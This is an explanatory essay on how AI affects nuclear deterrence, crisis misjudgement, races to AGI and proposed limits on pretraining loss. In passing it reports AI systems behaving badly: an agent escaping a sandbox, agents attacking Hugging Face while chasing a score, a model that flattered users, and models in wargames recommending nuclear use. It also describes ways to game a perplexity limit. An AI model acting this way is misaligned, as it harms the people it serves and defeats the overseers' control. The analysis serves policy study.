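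Small improvements in a country's ability to destroy enemy warheads can make it much more willing to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 warheads, and one government fears that the other will fire all of them. If it strikes first, it can destroy 90, and the remaining 10 will hit its cities. If it waits, it suffers either 100 hits or none. A leader who wanted only to minimise the average number of hits would strike once the chance of an enemy attack passed 10%. If AI let the country destroy 99 warheads, the leader would strike once that chance passed 1%. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to expect an attack.

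Real leaders have other reasons to wait, including not wanting to kill millions of people over a fear that may be mistaken. But the improved strike in this example still has a 63% chance of leaving at least one warhead intact, if the failures are independent. AI can therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it makes a disarming strike safe.

A country that doubts it could survive a first strike may also decide to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. China is moving in this direction. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, describes Chinese satellites that can detect a long-range missile about 90 seconds after launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three or four minutes. The same report put China's arsenal in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy completely, but launching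 on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous. A missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between the United States and China, so leaders would have to decide in less time than that.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem more likely to integrate AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed if they lack confidence in their second-strike capability. The Soviet Union, for instance, built a partly automated system, the "dead hand", to make sure it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers expect deterrence to survive, but warn of arms races, riskier ways of deploying weapons and dangerously short response times.

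### The Chinese ship

AI has already contributed to at least one false intelligence report that prompted plans for military action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a report that circulated through the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

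Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin, while American forces were preparing to board the vessel.

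The story rests on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted in October that nobody had independently verified it. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, who may have misread a cautious answer from the AI or trusted a confident one. Either way, someone passed on the conclusion and others acted on it.

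If the account is right, a false report made with AI can get far enough through the American system to start a military operation, even without AGI or a machine with aims of its own. To know how often this happens, we would need to know how many intelligence reports analysts prepare with AI, how many contain serious errors, and how many of those errors someone catches before they get that far. We would also need the same figures for analysts who work without AI.

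Analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched the cargo and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The resemblance to the 2026 case suggests that AI is a new cause of a kind of error that already existed. It may still make the problem worse, because an analyst with a chatbot can produce many more reports, each written fluently enough to look reliable.

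Saying that an incident "almost started a war" also involves guessing what would have happened next. China might have protested, as it did in 1993, or sent warships. Suppose a mistaken boarding had a 5% chance of leading to shooting between American and Chinese forces, the shooting had a 5% chance of becoming a major war, and the war had a 10% chance of becoming nuclear. The risk of nuclear war from one boarding would be 1 in 4,000. With ten such boardings a year, the risk would reach about 5% over twenty years. These figures are invented, but they show why the frequency of near misses matters more than how alarming any one sounds.

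A near miss can also be evidence that safeguards work, and officials did catch this error. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. One could take comfort from that, or worry that so much depended on one man's judgement. The ship case leaves a similar doubt, because officials corrected the error so late.

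### Accurate information and bad decisions

Better chatbots would make fewer mistakes about cargo, but Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that accurate information can contribute to a disaster too. They describe "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims, so that someone deeply moved by one death may see a million deaths as little more than a statistic.

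Slovic and Lin cite a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. It described a winnable ground war against Iran and offered a nuclear strike on a major city as a way to end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Another group read that it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many, and 27.6% still preferred it.

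The participants then saw both nuclear options together. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 looked moderate by comparison. The experiment did not involve AI, but an AI system that drew up a list of military options for a president could make a nuclear strike more attractive by including a deadlier one. This could happen even if every figure on the list were correct and nobody intended the effect.

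The experiment surveyed members of the public, who had no experienced advisers and no real lives at stake, so it is better evidence that presentation affects people's choices than that a president would choose a nuclear strike. Slovic and Lin also worry that information may arrive faster than officials can digest it. In their example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official wonders whether this is preparation for something worse. But moving launchers is one of the best ways to protect them from a first strike. A country that does this as a precaution can therefore make its neighbours nervous, and an AI that detects every movement will give them more to worry about.

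Language models may also give bad advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models played out international crises and resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. A New York Post headline in February called the models "bloodthirsty". The article considers the headline accurate in substance, but argues that the focus on machines launching missiles has distracted from more realistic threats.

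A rate like 95% depends on the game as well as the model. If a model had an 18% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 95% of games that lasted 15 turns. A model may also treat a wargame as fiction, in which escalation makes a better story and nobody dies. We therefore can't use such a result to estimate the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model is cautious because it sounds calm, especially if officials plan to rely on what they learn from rehearsing a crisis with models.

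### Could AI prevent misjudgements?

People have often misjudged crises without AI, so better machines might help. Rendall and colleagues, who fear an AI race, also note that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Sarah Kreps calls AGI a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, lists four ways AI could reduce nuclear risks. It could help to keep weapons safe from accidents and unauthorised use, make nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack, give leaders more time to decide, and help to calm a crisis. Making nuclear forces more likely to survive would directly strengthen deterrence.

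An AI that checks a warning in seconds gives leaders more time to think, unless they respond by planning to launch sooner. Even if an AI adviser is calmer than people, it might miss something they would notice. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI that assumed everyone would act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided in the Cuban missile crisis.

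AI's effect on confidence is harder to predict. As hacking improves, a government has more reason to suspect that an enemy has secretly broken into its systems. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely, since commanders who don't trust their own equipment will hesitate to start a complicated operation. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are compromised. Its leaders won't be more cautious if they don't suspect a problem, and they may not suspect one if their systems always report that everything is working.

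How much AI could help depends largely on whether its mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Suppose a rival prepares an attack on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of preparations but gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. When it sounds the alarm, the chance that an attack is coming is only about 1%, because days without preparations are far more common. If a second system with the same accuracy but independent errors also sounds the alarm, the chance rises to about 50%. If the second system is a copy of the first, or relies on the same misleading satellite image, its alarm adds no information and the chance is still about 1%. An official who wrongly assumed the two alarms were independent would overestimate the chance of an attack about fiftyfold.

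## Whether the race to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival

Governments and companies in a hurry have less time to check whether an alarm is real, test a model or talk to a rival. Some researchers therefore think the race to build AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. Others think slow progress towards AGI would be worse, because nuclear powers would spend decades guessing how far their rivals had got.

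In separate chapters of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly and openly towards AGI, while Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that competition at this speed is what makes a disaster likely.

### A long wait or a fast race

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state takes steps to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in response, especially if they can't tell defence from preparation for an attack. She thinks such uncertainty lay behind the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress can't be counted as missiles can, because it happens in data, code and private computing clusters, mostly inside companies whose plans may differ from their governments'.

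In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She considered the wait the most dangerous period, because rivals would have powerful systems that no outsider could assess. Faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade, for example.

Brundage expected a much shorter wait, predicting that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also thought companies were already cutting corners. Around 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Better procedures could explain some of this change, but they should also have led companies to fix more faults before release, and OpenAI had just had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. He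 added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

He expects this to end in one of four kinds of crisis: a "flash war", a pre-emptive war, a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack, or a loss of human control over an advanced system. In a flash war, automated systems on both sides would escalate before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

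Part of this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of waiting carries a 1% risk of a major war, and that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk that AGI goes wrong when it arrives. Over 20 years, the risk of war is about 18%. Halving the wait would cut it to about 10%, so hurrying would be worthwhile. If AGI were only two years away, halving the wait would cut the risk of war by about 1 point, which is less than the 5 points hurrying adds to the risk from AGI.

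Kreps's advice therefore makes most sense if AGI is as far off as she expects, which looks doubtful now that people are arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra already qualifies. That dispute also suggests that AGI could arrive without everyone agreeing that it has, in which case its arrival wouldn't end the uncertainty that worries her.

### Would competitors stay open?

Kreps favours a fast race only if it comes with transparency. She assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments and leading companies to see one another's test results, the size of their training runs and similar signs of progress. Without it, a fast race would involve the same uncertainty but leave less time to deal with it.

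She admits this openness might not last. A state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage. She hopes rivals would still take small steps that others could check, such as letting outsiders track their chips and energy use, because nobody gains from an accidental war.

Brundage expects something similar by default, an "intermediate degree of transparency". Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but it is harder to find out who controls it, what they use it for, or which new methods get more out of the same chips. He doubts this is enough for stability, and wants common safety standards and a way to verify them. Both want more openness, but Kreps thinks it could accompany a race, while Brundage thinks competition has to be restrained first.

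There is some evidence for both. Companies publish benchmark scores even when competition is fierce, since good scores attract customers. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that they also withhold whatever might help other developers, which seems to include the methods they used to make their models so good. A rival government trying to predict the next two years would need to know about those methods as well as the scores.

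More openness could also make accidents more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads developers to skimp on safety. A team that learns it is only slightly behind might skip a few tests to get in front. This doesn't refute Kreps, who is worried about wars that start through misjudgement, but disclosure that reduces the risk of such a war could increase the risk of an accident. Sharing what companies have learned about safety carries less of this risk than announcing who is ahead.

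### How a race connects the two dangers

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would expose the United States to a "triple risk" of losing the race, provoking a war, or helping to create a superintelligence that nobody controls. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would affect the winner as well as the loser.

A race makes loss of control more likely mainly by leaving less time for safety research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of models would then be out of date in half the time, so safety researchers would have half as long to study it or use it in their work. Testing also becomes less useful, because a developer in a close race may release a model even after a test finds a dangerous flaw, rather than fall behind.

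Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be careless. Suppose five companies could each release an unsafe system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

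A race also makes war more likely, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack first, and diplomats have less time to prevent it. It also makes control of Taiwan more important, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China could already go to war over the island.

These two dangers can make each other worse. If a government sees its rival skipping safety tests, it has to fear both that the rival will succeed and that the rival will lose control of its AI. If it responds by skipping tests too, it gives the rival the same two fears. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

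Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe and argue that solving alignment would by itself prevent only one, a takeover by a misaligned AGI. Avoiding the others, such as preventive war and gradual disempowerment, depends largely on laws, treaties and public debate, and parliamentary deliberation cannot be greatly sped up.

It is hard to say how much racing adds to these risks, since competition may influence developers' decisions but doesn't always determine them. Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the safer one, but OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra even though its competitors were close.

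### When racing is the best reply

The usual explanation for why anyone would race, if racing is so dangerous, is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out with two actors, A and B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

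The lone racer's payoff of 4 is based on winning a great prize at little risk. If the racer might lose control of the machine, the payoff should be lower. Subtracting 0.5 changes nothing important, because 3.5 is still more than the 3 each side gets from mutual restraint. But if we subtract more than 1, neither side gains by breaking that restraint. Subtracting 1.5, for instance, leaves a lone racer with only 2.5.

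Restraint is still fragile, because a government that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game now has two stable outcomes, in which either both governments hold back or both race, and each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the figures differently. They first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added catastrophic risks, which makes the outcome of a race worse without making racing less tempting. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce many of the risks.

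The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. If we treat them as real quantities, we can also work out how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before holding back makes sense for it too. In every version, an actor that holds back alone gets 0.

| Version | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 2 | No level is enough |
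| Mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Winning also brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | Complete certainty |
| Cooperation also brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | Over 33% |
| Original, with 1.5 off for the lone racer | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Over 80% |

The third row shows that doubts about the prize hardly help on their own, since the slightest suspicion of the rival would still lead both sides to race. Most of the improvement in the fourth row comes from the benefits of cooperation. In the revisions, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the added catastrophic risks when both sides race but not when only one does, although a lone racer can also lose control of its machine. Including this risk would strengthen their case.

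*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the gloomier conclusion that fear of being second will drive both sides to race, however terrible the catastrophe might be. Its model treats the catastrophe as a loss that both sides share, which cancels out when each side compares its options. Suppose B is already racing, and the resulting danger takes 3 off everyone's payoff in the original game. A now gets −3 by holding back and −1 by racing, so racing is still better by 2.

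If A's own racing adds to the danger, the danger no longer cancels out when A compares its options. Suppose the added danger lowers A's payoff from racing by a further 2.5, to −3.5. A should then hold back even though B won't. A second racer probably does add danger, since it is another developer that could have an accident and it gives the first one less time. It is harder to judge whether it adds enough to make holding back the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

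Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on how far one state leads, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure both are that they can build the machine, and how bad losing control would be. They find four possible "worlds":

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.
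- In "Preemption", both race, even if they know it will probably end badly. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In "Trust", each would pause if it could count on the other to do so.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

A simpler calculation shows roughly how bad a catastrophe would have to seem for a government to prefer pausing. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. A government that was sure to win if it raced alone, but faced a 15% chance of catastrophe, would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both sides paused, it would have an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3, which means the catastrophe is more than twice as bad as victory is good. If the loser still received 0.3, for example because the winner shared its medicines and technology, pausing would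 be worth 0.65 and the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

Human extinction would easily pass either threshold for most people, but the decision to race or pause depends on how likely and how bad leaders believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived danger is growing, and cite open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. (Two of these researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.) Polls of the public are only indirect evidence of what leaders believe. In the model, confidence also encourages racing, since a pause is the better choice in more cases when neither side is sure that it can win. This is another problem for Kreps's hope that clearer information would calm everyone down.

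### Counting outcomes and counting causes

Someone who fears AGI itself and someone who fears the race to build it may agree about every probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of a race and that the risks are as follows.

| | If there is a race | If there is no race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 4% | 7.6% |
| Major war | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
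| Total | 15% | 5% | 11% |

The overall risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points for takeover and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points for war. The total is 11 points, ignoring the small chance that both happen. Takeover makes up 7.6 of these, so AGI itself is the main danger if we ask which disaster is more likely. But if governments could prevent the race, the total would fall to 5, so we can also attribute 6 of the 11 points, more than half, to the race.

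Both are right, because one counts outcomes and the other counts causes. The two shares add up to 13.6, which is more than the total, because both include the 3.6 points that a race adds to the risk of takeover, where takeover is the outcome and the race is the cause. In this example, making takeover impossible would remove more risk than preventing the race. Preventing the race might still be the better policy if it were easier to achieve.

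People disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI would be if it were built slowly and carefully. MIRI might put the risk of takeover at 90% without a race and 95% with one. If the chance of a race is 60%, the overall risk is 93%, and preventing the race would lower it only to 90%. An optimist about engineering might put the risk at 1% without a race and 10% with one. The overall risk would then be 6.4%, and preventing the race would lower it to 1%. So the more confident people are that careful developers could control AGI, the larger the share of the danger they should attribute to racing.

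### The case for racing

Many people who accept that a race is dangerous still want their own country to win it. *Against racing to AGI* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, as the best-known recent advocate of this view. He wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and feared that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could rule for ever. This is a serious worry, especially if no other country could resist.

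Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on alignment and still finish first, which a country level with its rival can't do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but mention other arguments for it. AGI could cure diseases, so with every year of delay, people would die who could have been saved. Safety researchers may also need highly capable models to study and to help with the research, in which case slower progress would slow them down too.

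The case for racing is strongest if the rival will race regardless. Suppose China is certain to race, and that if the United States holds back, there is an 8% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance that China wins. If the United States also races, suppose the chance of catastrophe rises to 10% and the chance that China wins falls to 40%. Racing then increases the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and reduces the risk of a Chinese victory by 50, so an American government should race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 25 times as bad as a Chinese victory.

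The answer changes if restraint might be mutual. Suppose there is an even chance that China would hold back if the United States did, and that mutual restraint would cut the risk of catastrophe to 4% and prevent a Chinese victory. Holding back then carries a 6% chance of catastrophe and a 45% chance of a Chinese victory. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by only 5. A government should therefore hold back if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.25 times as bad as a Chinese victory. These numbers are made up to illustrate how much the case for racing depends on the belief that the rival's decision is already fixed.

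Rendall and colleagues have other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead helps with safety only if the government uses it to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

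The lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale whose highest level would keep out the best-resourced spies, and report that most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. If China can steal the leading models, the United States will have taken on the risks of a race in exchange for a lead of a few months.

In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. They believe that AI could in principle give one superpower total dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is its best option even given how rivals would react. The third claim gets too little attention. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still couldn't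 impose its will on them, and China is much stronger than either. If neither country can achieve dominance, both could race for years and end up in another nuclear stand-off, with more dangerous weapons and less trust.

### Is China racing?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety, that America ought to slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He noticed that many people who rely on this argument begin by saying they are not experts on China.

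Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that China was not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He suggests that some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. In early 2025 Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it wanted AI for world dominance, and thought the party was mostly interested in particular applications. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Beijing's policy priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

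Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further in 2025 and denied that anyone was in a true race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, its main rival, under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it put winning above everything else.

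In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the US in self-improving AI. In November, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

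The Chinese government seems to be worried as well as ambitious. In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for slower development. A few days later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs points out that China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail.

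Chinese companies are competing to build more capable AI, and some are pursuing the kind of self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence. A company that only wanted to catch up with its American competitors would also try to automate its research, so this doesn't show that Beijing has joined a race for world dominance. But these efforts make the older evidence less reassuring, because a commercial project could quickly become a national one if it began to succeed.

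An American attempt to win a race to AGI could also start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing would convince rivals that restraint was hopeless and that they had to race too. The 50% chance of Chinese restraint in the earlier example therefore depends partly on the United States, and each announcement that a race is under way probably lowers it.

Corner-cutting doesn't depend on China, however. Brundage's examples come from American companies competing mainly with one another for customers, so testing could remain too short even if China had no interest in AGI. The danger of war depends more on governments, but they needn't both be racing, since one might attack the other out of mistaken fear.

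## What each view would have governments and companies do first

A government that thinks AGI is dangerous in itself will first want to stop anyone from building a machine that people can't control. A government more worried about how its rivals will react will want a reliable line to their leaders, and data centres that can survive an attack. People who don't think AGI marks a threshold would start with hospitals, power companies and the agencies that already regulate them. Much of this could go ahead at the same time, but some measures reduce one danger while increasing another.

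### Research, limits and pauses

If the danger comes from the machine's own goals, the first job is to learn how to set and check those goals. That requires better training methods, better ways to read a model's reasoning, and tests that a model can't recognise as tests. Carlsmith's estimate supports this priority, because the difficulty of building systems that are both safe and useful was one of the two figures that most affected his total. But researchers can't promise results by a given date, so people with this view also want to hold capabilities back until safety catches up.

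MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting dangerous research and the size of training runs, while people could go on using today's AI. In a talk on the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggests an international body to monitor compliance, with penalties that could range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. He accepts that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

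Destroying infrastructure could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters also want to avoid. If members agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, a strike would be less surprising than a raid by one country acting alone. But that agreement would help little if the accused country had nuclear weapons and denied breaking the rules.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman make a looser proposal, asking AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI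 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), which would mean that alignment research alone is not enough.

A limit needs a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

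log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

p₁ is the probability for the first token, p₂ is the probability for the second, and N is the number of tokens. Better models have lower scores. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's ways of auditing alignment to work less well by then. He would have companies promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

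Governments and companies may not have long to agree on what to do first. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity (lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

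### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

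A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. This could make things worse, because models can learn to chase a score at that stage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have done.

Companies could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

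Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they score 0.70 and 0.56. This problem looks fixable, since an auditor could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared set of texts.

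A more serious difficulty is that models could improve very quickly once the limit ends. Companies could go on discovering better training methods without using them, then put them to use if the limit loosened or they left the agreement. Spies might also steal the unused methods. A limit meant to prevent loss of control could therefore produce a sudden shift in power, which gives a rival more reason to attack than a gradual shift does.

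Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because even a temporary delay would give researchers more time, and companies could add other restrictions later. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted the search for new training methods. This added restriction would be harder to check, because research ideas leave fewer traces than data centres.

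Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI reports that, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop by itself for a while, but the cost explains why OpenAI wants its competitors to stop too.

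Kaplan's own priority is to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are more directly related to the danger than a text-prediction score, but they require more judgement. If an engineer approves an experiment that an AI designed, ran and wrote up, two honest auditors might disagree about who did the research.

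Amodei recommends five principles for US legislation, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees with him that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that even its best practices fall well short of what is needed.

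### Preventing a war over AI

People who mainly fear rival states would first have governments make sure their leaders can talk in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A similar line for AI incidents would let a government explain that an escaped AI agent, not its army, had attacked a foreign power grid. The other side might not believe it, but would probably be more willing to listen if officials had already rehearsed such a conversation.

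In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that Washington should plan for such crises whether or not officials expect rapid progress. They compare AI with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind those events, but they mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Planning takes few resources, and it would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

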